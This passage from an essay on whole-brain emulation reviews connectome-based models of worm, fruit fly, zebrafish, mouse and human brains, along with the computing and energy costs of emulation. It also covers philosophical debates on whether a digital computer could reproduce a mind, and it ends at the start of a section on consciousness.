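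When the modellers removed the synapses or the neurons' fibres, the activity changed drastically and the simulated worm moved forward less well. This is limited evidence about real worms, because the modellers had tuned the synapses with everything else in place, so removing almost any large part would probably have done damage. The model also reproduces only one behaviour, while real worms learn, sleep and search for their preferred temperature. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, although Randi and colleagues found that some of the worm's neurons seem to communicate without synapses.

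Another approach leaves out the biology. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each worm's future neural activity. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, accurate predictions over about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation and not an emulation, because its parts don't correspond to parts of a worm.

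Worms also differ from one another more than people once thought. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Perhaps many of those connections don't matter much, or perhaps each worm's other settings compensate for the differences, as in the lobster circuits. A modeller who combines one worm's wiring with another's activity could go wrong if the settings compensate, but not if the connections don't matter much.

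### The fruit fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a much simpler model of a much larger brain in 2024. It has more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses voltage in their absence, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical settings. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

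w_ij = W · s_j · n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses, taken from the connectome. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had inferred which from electron microscope images. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one the researchers fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

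Shiu and colleagues then switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with real flies in which they had activated, silenced or recorded the same neurons. Most comparisons concerned feeding and antennal grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 percent for motor behaviour. The model also correctly predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

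This is impressive for a model that leaves out so much. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons. These omissions evidently make little difference when working out how the signal from tasting sugar reaches the mouthparts.

But the test was fairly easy. Feeding and grooming are among the best understood fly behaviors, and the researchers had used the feeding circuit to set W. Predicting whether a neuron contributes to feeding is also a much coarser test than predicting exactly when it fires. This may explain why predictions from wiring did so well here and so badly in Randi and colleagues' worms, where most of the tested pairs of neurons have no well-known function. The worm also relies more on signals outside synapses,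 and few of its neurons spike. Nobody knows how the fly model would do on thousands of randomly chosen pairs.

A second fly model from 2024, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers the part of the visual system that detects motion. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. The researchers took the wiring of a small region from electron microscopy and repeated it across the visual field, because the fly's visual system is made of repeating columns. They didn't know how strong the synapses were or how quickly each type of cell responded. They set these values by training the model to detect the direction of motion in clips from an animated film, rather than by fitting them to recordings.

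The model's cells then turned out to behave like real ones. Some types responded to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and the cells known as T4 and T5 preferred particular directions of motion. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the model's predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments. When Lappalainen and colleagues altered the wiring, or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, the results got much worse. So a model of this part of the fly's brain needs the right wiring and synapse signs, but it apparently doesn't need spikes, since this model's neurons don't spike.

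This method needs a task to train on, and detecting motion is a good choice because biologists already knew what that part of the fly's brain is for. Nobody could write down the task that a person's frontal cortex performs, let alone how one particular person performs it. Flies are also easier to model because their brains differ little from one fly to another. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, while much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

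### A virtual fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video in which a virtual fly walks toward food, stops to groom itself and then eats, next to a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on social media, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is a good deal more modest. Shiu, who is now the company's head of engineering, and four colleagues had joined the two 2024 models to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

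1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. A program reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain toward the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "go forward".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

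A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the program reads only a handful, including two that control steering and one that controls forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers that learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

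Preserving Hope, a newsletter, objects that the brain model contributes very little to the behavior in Eon's video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model has none of them. A short script that made the body groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. This objection seems right. The brain model may still be good, but the evidence for that is the 164 predictions from 2024, and the video adds almost nothing.

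The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how a team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point by connecting a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. The team used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network, by trial and error, to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The resulting model walked like a fly. Since worms have no legs, the walking can't have come from the worm's wiring.

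Eon's method differed slightly, because its team set the link between brain and body by hand and used walking controllers that others had trained. In both cases, though, the realistic movement came from a part that had learned from real flies. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Running the system with randomly shuffled wiring would be a good test. If the fly behaved just as well, its behaviour would not be evidence about the connectome.

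Shiu agrees that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg argues in defence that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that the 2024 brain model would then already have been a partial upload, as would any model that uses some anatomical wiring, so the word "upload" would mean little.

Eon's work is still useful because a brain model that runs in a loop with a body lets researchers study what happens when an action changes what the animal senses. The male fly connectome should help because it includes the nerve cord, so modellers could in principle send the brain's signals to the body along the fly's own route. By mid-September 2026, hobbyists had used the connectome to make videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined those with available code and found that most did not show a full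 loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which the fly plays a rhythm game, said the fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### Fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film most of the brain of a living fish. They know less about its wiring, and in 2025 people were still correcting the first whole-brain reconstructions (Zanichelli et al., 2025). Models of the fish therefore tend to start from recorded activity. For the ZAPBench benchmark, researchers filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, at one image per second, and challenged modellers to predict the next 30 seconds of activity. Activity further in the future is harder to predict. In one attempt, also training a model on two other fish did not improve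 its predictions.

A smaller fish model did start from wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish, including the circuits that hold the eyes still, and used the synapse counts to build a very simple model. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. So one animal's wiring can predict some neural responses in other fish of its species, at least for a reflex.

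Models of mammal brains cover only parts of the brain or use invented wiring. The Allen Institute for Brain Science modelled a column of the mouse's visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, 52,000 of them in detail, and adjusted the connections until the firing resembled recordings. The model reproduced average firing rates and the neurons' preferences for certain directions, and other researchers later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But a later study found that the model's pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex was wrong, and researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to correct it.

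The Blue Brain Project built a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders had no connectome, so they put synapses where the branches of simulated neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the density in real tissue. Critics such as Yves Frégnac object that the result is realistic only in a statistical sense. Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex. It can predict how individual neurons will respond to films the mouse has not yet seen, which makes it a good stand-in for some experiments. But its internal workings are those of an artificial network, so it doesn't show how the mouse's neurons produce their responses.

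The largest models are of the human brain, and they are the least like emulations. Lu and colleagues built one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They estimated the connections between parts of the brain from scans that divide it into cubes three millimetres wide, and adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled a real one, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But such a signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so no model neuron corresponds to a particular neuron in a real brain.

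In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains are three to eight years away, and that a human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. Preserving Hope writes that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought an uploaded fly was decades away. Both estimates for the fly could be reasonable, because they may refer to different things. An "emulation" might only have to match a fly's brain at some chosen level of detail, while Preserving Hope expects an uploaded fly to do everything the original could, even in situations it had never met.

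### Recordings and interventions

Modellers often test a model by comparing its activity with recordings it was not trained on. This is worth doing, but a model can pass and still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose neuron 3 receives signals from neurons 1 and 2, and its activity is

x₃ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose also that neurons 1 and 2 are always equally active in the recordings. Then x₃ is (w₁ + w₂) times x₁, so the recordings determine the sum of the two weights but not the weights themselves. If the sum is 1, neuron 3 might depend entirely on neuron 1, entirely on neuron 2, or equally on both. All three models fit the recordings perfectly, and more recordings of the same kind won't separate them. An experimenter can do so by silencing neuron 1. Neuron 3 will then fall silent if the first model is right, carry on as before if the second is, or drop to half its activity if the third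 is.

Real neurons are rarely perfectly synchronized, but their activity is often strongly correlated, and a brain has far more unknowns than this example. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, and they call for data from experiments that activate or silence particular neurons.

Predicting brain activity under new conditions matters even more for uploading than for ordinary neuroscience, because a person's life after the scan would include situations unlike any in the recordings. Moving the person into a simulated body would change nearly every sensory signal at once, so a model that had only learned to reproduce familiar activity might do badly from the first day.

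For this reason, the fly model's 91 percent is better evidence than the human model's correlation of 0.75, even though the human model has far more neurons and more detailed synapses. Interventions can also help to build a model. Cowley and colleagues (2024) silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded six features of the males' movement and song in 459 courting pairs. They trained a network with one unit for each type, switching off the matching unit whenever the data came from flies with that type silenced. Although the network was trained only on behaviour, the activity of its units had a correlation of 35 percent with recordings from real neurons. That is modest, but training on normal flies alone would have constrained the role of each unit much less.

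Testing every possible intervention is infeasible, because a fly's brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) suggest testing only pairs that share a synapse, which would reduce the number to roughly two million. This assumes that neurons without a direct synapse have little direct effect on each other, but the worm experiments suggest that some do affect each other directly. Strong artificial stimulation may also push a brain into states it never reaches naturally, so a model could fail such a test and still predict the brain's activity in everyday life well.

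Some researchers prefer to test behaviour. Zador and colleagues (2023) propose an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's. Passing such a test can't be enough to establish emulation, as Brunton's worm-brained fly shows. Zanichelli and colleagues want a set of tests that combines neural activity, behaviour and interventions, and they note that the field has no agreed standard.

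### What researchers can measure

The existing models don't show which biological details an emulation needs. They differ in species, wiring, type of neuron and test all at once, so it's rarely clear why one does better than another. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. They conclude that the importance of gap junctions, particular proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators is still poorly understood.

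They also think that a lack of data holds the field back more than a lack of computers. One graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system, but nobody has the measurements to say what most of its neurons should do. No one has recorded a whole brain, even a worm's, at the level of single neurons and single spikes. The figures they collected show how recordings trade coverage against speed:

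| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at the same time | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 150 | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | More than 70,000 | 1 |
| Zebrafish larva, by voltage | 100,000 | 25,000 to 33,000 | More than 200 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Cells in the top third of the brain | 8 to 12 |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 2 |

Most of these methods track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active but changes too slowly to show every spike. The voltage recording of the zebrafish is fast enough, but it comes from a single fish. In humans, one probe can pick up the spikes of about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't see individual cells deep in a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain at this level will never be possible.

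Scanning a dead brain doesn't have this problem, because technicians can take as long as they like. Researchers therefore hope to learn from small animals how structure determines activity, and then to work out the activity of larger brains from their structure. In one encouraging result, Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But researchers would still have to find similar rules for ion channels, receptors and other components, and show that rules from a fish or a mouse also hold in people.

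A 2026 review of "digital twin" brains, led by Ruohan Zhang, reaches a similar conclusion. A digital twin is a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains the review's "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, how faithful a model can be depends on how detailed, complete and up to date the measurements are, not just on how many neurons it has. For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining detailed microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the person's whole brain.

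That could work well for predicting how a disease will progress or how a patient will respond to treatment. It would suit uploading much less, because the statistical maps would fill the gaps with what is typical of human brains, and a person's memories are specific to that person. If a digital twin's predictions are wrong, researchers can measure the living brain again and correct the model. They could only compare an upload made by destructive scanning with recordings made before the brain was sliced, and they could no longer intervene in the original to see whether the upload responds the same way.

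## Whether a digital computer could do what the brain does

Even if researchers had all the measurements they now lack and could write down the right equations for one person's brain, a computer would still have to work through those equations fast enough, and with little enough energy, for the person to live on in it. Some philosophers doubt that any digital computer could do this, either because it would need too much energy or because they think brains work in a fundamentally different way.

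### Medium independence

Piccinini, in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, calls a process medium-independent if its definition refers only to certain "degrees of freedom", meaning ways in which a medium can vary, and not to any particular medium. Morse code is an example, because it needs only a difference between short and long signals and so works equally well with a torch, a telegraph or a pencil. Mousetraps are multiply realizable, since they come in many designs, but catching mice is not medium-independent, because any definition of a mousetrap has to mention mice, which are a particular kind of physical thing.

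Piccinini thinks all computation is medium-independent, including analogue computation, which uses continuously varying quantities instead of digits. He also thinks brains compute, partly because other materials could reproduce the pattern of a neuron's spikes. If he is right, something without neurons could in principle carry out the same computations.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta objects that the brain does not work by spikes alone. For example, a spike usually triggers the release of a transmitter, which works because its molecules fit particular receptors. Chirimuuta also denies, in *The Brain Abstracted*, that the success of computational models shows that the brain is a computer. The philosopher Corey Maley goes further and rejects Piccinini's whole account of computation. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account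 of Computation*, Maley argues that the account fails on either of two ways of understanding medium independence.

An uploader could get a working model without winning this dispute, just as forecasters can calculate what a storm will do even though a storm isn't a computer. Piccinini's view would add a reason to think that the computer does the same thing as the brain and doesn't merely predict it. But Piccinini also distinguishes simulating a machine from being one. A Dell computer can simulate an Apple and compute the same function, but it has a different architecture and goes through different steps. So a conventional computer that runs a model of a brain might not carry out the brain's computation in the way the brain does, even if that computation is medium-independent.

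### Possible in principle and possible in time

People often support substrate independence with the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with unlimited tape, can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Thagard (2022) points out in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that a Turing machine also has no power source and no deadline. The thesis therefore doesn't establish whether a real computer would finish a calculation before it ran out of time or electricity. It also doesn't establish that everything a neuron does follows a step-by-step procedure, though none of the brain mechanisms in this debate, apart from some speculative quantum ones, seems impossible to compute.

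A rough estimate of the time needed starts from the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to work out the effect at every synapse the spike reaches, so

operations per second = synapses × mean firing rate × operations per synaptic event

If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, neurons fire once a second on average, and each synaptic event takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ operations per second. These inputs are uncertain. Thagard's figure of about 10,000 connections for each of 86 billion neurons gives nearly nine times as many synapses, and a mean rate of ten spikes a second would multiply the total by another ten. Together these would raise it to about 10¹⁷.

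Computers that can do that much arithmetic already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues put the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the simplest kind of brain model were enough to reproduce a person's mind, processing speed would not be a serious obstacle.

### What more detail costs

The estimate above leaves out the neurons themselves. Simulating one millisecond of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple kind used in the 2024 fly model, takes 4 to 40 operations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels that produce a spike, takes a few hundred to well over a thousand. To include dendrites, modellers divide each neuron into compartments and run a similar set of equations for each. The table below applies these figures to 86 billion neurons and assumes 1,000 operations per millisecond for each Hodgkin-Huxley compartment.

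| What the computer calculates | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, only when a spike arrives | 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses, every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 10 | 10¹⁹ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 4,000 to 40,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 1 compartment | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 5 compartments | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
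| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 500 compartments | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 500 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, although they describe the same synapses. Most simulation software updates every synapse at every time step, even when nothing has happened there. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This saves much less computation with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because their voltages change all the time.

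Zanichelli and colleagues considered an emulation with five compartments per neuron and synapses that weaken with use. They concluded that emulating a human brain this way would take a computer close in capability to Colossus, the AI company xAI's 100,000-chip cluster, which could in theory do 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. So the most computationally demanding row of the table is conceivable on existing hardware. But their version leaves out neuromodulators, glia and long-term changes in synapses. The emulation might recognise old friends, but it would be unable to form new memories.

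Going much further would take enormous computing power. The estimates in the 2008 roadmap run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much of the cell's biochemistry the model includes. At the high end, a machine as fast as Colossus would need about 300 years to simulate one second of a person's life. Simulating every atom is harder still. Such simulations usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, and a few millionths at best, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models.

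Storing and moving data are bottlenecks as well as arithmetic, because a computer must hold the state of every synapse and move it to where the calculation happens. One 32-bit number per synapse takes up 400 terabytes, so El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would hold about 13 numbers per synapse. Every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Lu and colleagues needed 14,000 graphics processors for their human-scale model, which had simple neurons.

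Whether a computer could run a person's mind in practice therefore depends heavily on how much fine detail a model can leave out and still preserve that mind. A large organisation could probably afford a computer that models each neuron as a few compartments. Nobody could afford one that tracks the positions of individual proteins, and better chips wouldn't change that for a very long time.

### Thagard's energy argument

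Thagard thinks that philosophers have ignored energy, and that taking it seriously refutes substrate independence. His argument has four steps:

1. Any real system depends on energy to process information.
2. How it gets and uses that energy depends on what it is made of.
3. So how it processes information also depends on what it is made of.
4. This means that substrate independence is false.

The human brain runs on around 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would have needed half a gigawatt on the computers of 2020, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. That is 25 million times what the brain uses. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $220 million a year for one person.

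The power needed depends a great deal on the hardware, though. Neuromorphic chips have many small processors that work in parallel and send signals only when needed, somewhat as neurons do. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and uses 70 milliwatts. About 390,000 of these chips would have as many synapses as a human brain and would use 27 kilowatts. This ignores the energy needed for communication between the chips, and the artificial neurons are very simple. Still, 27 kilowatts is about 18,000 times less than half a gigawatt, and the chips are made of the same sort of material as an ordinary computer.

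Thagard admits that his argument isn't strictly deductive, since "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He uses the phrase to mean that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other. On that reading, the first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth follows only if the changes are of a kind that matters to minds. A brain and a pocket calculator use different amounts of energy to add 7 and 5, but both get 12. If thinking is like adding in this respect, changing the hardware changes the energy used but not the thought.

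Energy could matter more than this in two ways. First, a system that is short of energy may be too slow, and an animal that recognises a predator too late doesn't survive. This matters for evolution, but someone could pay for a faster computer. Second, Thagard also suggests that the brain mechanisms behind consciousness use a lot of energy and so might depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use. If true, this would be a serious objection to functional sufficiency, but he offers it only as a possibility. Using a lot of energy is not evidence of needing a particular kind. Aluminium smelters use a great deal of electricity, but they work the same whether it comes from coal or a dam.

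Thagard's own conclusion is more modest than his fourth step. He says that substrate independence fails in important real cases and can't be taken for granted in the others. This seems right, but it is a claim about energy requirements, so it counts against uploading to the extent that the energy required is prohibitive.

### Would evolution have made a brain that a computer could copy?

Chirimuuta's argument also starts from energy but is about what kind of thing a brain is likely to be. She calls a system practically medium-independent if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

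1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything we know the system can do.

Today's artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they reproduce only some of what a brain area does. A model of all the brain's molecular signals might have the opposite problem.

Chirimuuta then argues that evolution would not have produced a practically medium-independent brain, because such systems are wasteful. Suppose you signal with your arm. If you use only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit. If your friend can distinguish eight angles, each signal carries three bits, and the arm takes no more energy to maintain. The eight-angle code carries more information because it uses the way the arm rotates at the shoulder, which also makes it harder to transfer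 to a light switch. Chirimuuta makes the same point in a blog post, *The case against medium independence* (2024), which responds to Piccinini and Neal Anderson's claim that medium-independent processes can occur at any scale of space and time. She replies that a code that works at every scale won't be efficient at any of them.

Digital computers ignore nearly all the physical properties of their parts and use energy to keep those properties from interfering, for instance by running fans. Neurons need a lot of energy, so natural selection would have favoured saving it. According to work by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin that Chirimuuta cites, most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, while spikes, which use more, are reserved for fast messages over long distances. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain probably uses so many properties of living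 cells that no sparse description could capture what it does. If so, human-like general intelligence, in which she includes consciousness and understanding, would not be feasible on digital hardware.

This is a better argument than McLean's claim that brains gain nothing from separating software from hardware, because it gives a positive reason for evolution to mix them. But a mechanism can depend heavily on the physical properties of its material and still take little computation to model. Almost nothing else in the brain could do adenosine's job, for example, yet a model may need only one slowly changing number for the adenosine in each small region.

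Noise also limits how many physical properties a brain can exploit, as Chirimuuta accepts. If you signal to a friend with your arm on a windy day, your friend can't distinguish a thousand different angles. Lobster circuits can keep the same rhythm with very different ion channels, which suggests that nervous systems don't use every detail of their cells to carry information.

Philosophers such as Zoe Drayson reply that the efficiency of neurons is irrelevant, because a computation can be medium-independent even if one medium is much better at it than the others. Chirimuuta thinks this reply achieves little if the alternative would need "a data centre the size of Asia". She is right that possibility in principle isn't enough for someone who wants to upload a mind. Her argument gives a reason to expect that modelling the brain's chemical signals would take a lot of computation, but she says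 that someone still has to estimate how much. Until then, we don't know whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something that no technology could overcome.

### Speed and the body

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended functionalism for decades, but he thought some functionalists took the comparison between minds and software too far. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he responds to John Searle's argument that no computer program could be enough for a mind. One of Dennett's points is that speed is part of what a mind does. Minds exist to guide behaviour as events happen, so a system that took a year to notice an approaching car wouldn't be doing what your mind does, even if it reached the same conclusion by the same steps.

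An upload, unlike a robot, could avoid this problem if its surroundings were simulated too. The programmers could slow the surroundings down along with the brain, so the simulated car would arrive no sooner than it should, and the upload would notice nothing odd. But at a thousandth of normal speed, a one-minute chat with a living relative would take the relative nearly 17 hours. A slow upload might therefore still have a mind, but it would have to run faster to rejoin human life.

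Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, adds that nervous systems are not neutral media. A telephone line is fairly neutral, since a message is the same whether copper or glass carries it. But nerves had to control bodies that already existed, with muscles and glands that respond to particular chemicals, so whether a signal works depends on what it is made of. This is a good objection to the idea that a chip in someone's head could control their body. It has less force against a full emulation, which also simulates the glands, though that makes the model larger.

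According to *Questioning computationalism*, an essay on LessWrong, Dennett later thought that competition between neurons for energy might be essential to intelligence. The essay first responds that programmers can simulate competition in software, and have done so for decades with genetic algorithms, which breed better solutions by letting candidates compete. That is a fair reply if only the pattern of competition matters, but not if the neurons must compete for something they actually need.

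### Biological computation

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes and deny that it computes as a digital machine does. Milinkovic summarises their theory, which they call biological computationalism, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. On their account, computation in brains has three properties that computation in ordinary computers lacks:

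- It is hybrid. Spikes are discrete events, but they occur within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and each affects the other.
- It is inseparable across scales. Causes run between ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain, with no boundary between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it.
- Energy shapes it. The brain's limited supply affects how it learns, what it can represent and which patterns of activity are stable.

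Computers can simulate hybrid systems without much difficulty. Even the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is hybrid, with a voltage that changes smoothly and a spike that happens all at once, and computers simulate millions of those. Inseparability is a more serious obstacle because it amounts to denying scale separation, and the table above shows how quickly the amount of computation rises when a model has to include the lower levels. Under the theory, the whole brain is inseparable in this way, but the evidence is mixed. Some models that leave out nearly everything below the synapse have done well on limited tasks.

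A program can include a simulated energy supply that limits what its simulated neurons do, but the computer itself would not be short of energy in the same way. Milinkovic and Aru would probably say this is the difference that matters, since they think the brain's algorithm can't be separated from its substrate. In their view, a digital computer simulates the brain's functions, while a brain computes by physically unfolding in time.

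Milinkovic says that a machine built from other materials could be conscious, so this isn't an argument for "biology or nothing". The machine would need the right kind of computation, with events and continuous fields affecting one another across scales under real limits on energy. The theory rules out only the idea that a sufficiently good program on a conventional computer would be enough for consciousness. Uploading would then require building a new kind of device and somehow giving it one person's memories.

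Milinkovic and Aru, like Cao, give reasons to think that some features of brains would be extremely hard to reproduce in machines. But as Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, nobody has shown that those features are the ones that matter for consciousness.

### Mortal computation

An ordinary program can run on another machine if the first one breaks. But in mortal computation, the program can't be separated from its device, so the computation is lost when the device stops working.

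A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an analogue chip multiplies its input by a stored setting w, and also by a gain g that varies from chip to chip because of tiny flaws in manufacture:

output = g × w × input

A chip that has to learn to multiply its input by 6 will learn the setting 3 if its gain is 2. On a chip whose gain is 1.5, the same setting will multiply the input by only 4.5. The setting is useful only on a chip with the same flaws. A brain presumably contains billions of such adjustments, because each synapse has developed among particular cells.

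Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, uses the idea of mortal computation to argue against uploading. Following the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, Wang says that mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy, is specific to one physical system, and wears out. Wang finds the same features in consciousness, because the brain uses much less energy under deep anaesthesia, every experience belongs to one subject, and consciousness fades with sleep, disease and death.

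Wang argues that if consciousness is mortal computation, an upload that runs as ordinary software has no consciousness, so surviving that way is pointless. A conscious upload must have its own energy flow, peculiarities and decay, so its consciousness belongs to it and not to the person who was scanned. Replacing neurons gradually would not help, because each replacement removes some of the structure that made the brain that person's. Wang thinks ordinary turnover in the brain is different because the brain manages it itself, within a system that keeps its own organisation.

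The parallels between consciousness and mortal computation are suggestive at most. A lamp also needs a constant flow of energy and eventually wears out, but it isn't conscious. And an experience belonging to one subject doesn't imply that the subject's hardware can't be copied, just as a private diary can be photocopied.

In the chip example, a copy could succeed if an engineer measured both gains and worked out that the second chip needs a setting of 4. Proposals for emulation aim to copy the brain's equivalent of g as well as w, so the question is again whether a scan could capture all the peculiarities that matter. If it could, the first half of the dilemma would depend on the claim that software can't be conscious however accurate it is, which belongs to the debate over functional sufficiency. The second half concerns personal identity, and someone could accept it and still think a computer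 could have a mind exactly like yours.

### Continuous, chaotic and quantum brains

Neurons can spike at any moment, and their voltages can take any value within a range, but a digital computer has to divide time into steps and round every number. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that halving the time step typically doubles the amount of computation, and that modellers often choose the step by rule of thumb. Standard 64-bit numbers keep 52 binary digits of precision, but some neural models use 8 bits or fewer per number to save memory.

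Digital computers round numbers, and in a chaotic system the small errors this introduces grow. If an error doubles every T seconds, a simulation accurate to one part in 2⁵² will stop matching the system after about 52T seconds, and doubling the number of digits only doubles that time. No digital computer could therefore simulate a chaotic brain exactly for long. Seth and others have suggested that this difference between brains and computers might matter for consciousness.

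Klatzmann and Doerig reply with a comparison to the weather, which is also continuous and chaotic. Forecasts go wrong after a while because tiny errors grow, but chaotic systems stay within an attractor, the set of states they settle into. A climate model can therefore get the long-run statistics right, and reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes, without predicting the weather on a particular day. Similarly, a computer might capture what matters about a brain without matching its exact sequence of states.

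This argument is convincing about chaos, and it fits Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, which already allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise. A person's memories, skills and temperament presumably correspond to the climate. But a climate model with the wrong figure for how much sunlight clouds reflect will settle into the wrong climate, however precise its arithmetic. More precise arithmetic wouldn't correct a wrong or missing parameter in an upload either.

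Klatzmann and Doerig leave aside the argument that a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane is not wet. They ask anyone who thinks that continuity or chaos is essential to consciousness to say what role it plays. A proponent might predict, for example, that people lose consciousness whenever their brain is in the wrong part of its attractor, and then test this. Analogue hardware would avoid time steps and rounding, but Linssen and Koene note that it has other limits, such as electrical noise and differences between components.

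A few theorists, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, have proposed that consciousness involves quantum processes that no computer could calculate, but there is no good evidence that such processes occur in the brain. A digital computer can in principle calculate ordinary quantum effects, though often very slowly, so those would be a smaller problem.

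## Whether the right organisation is enough for consciousness

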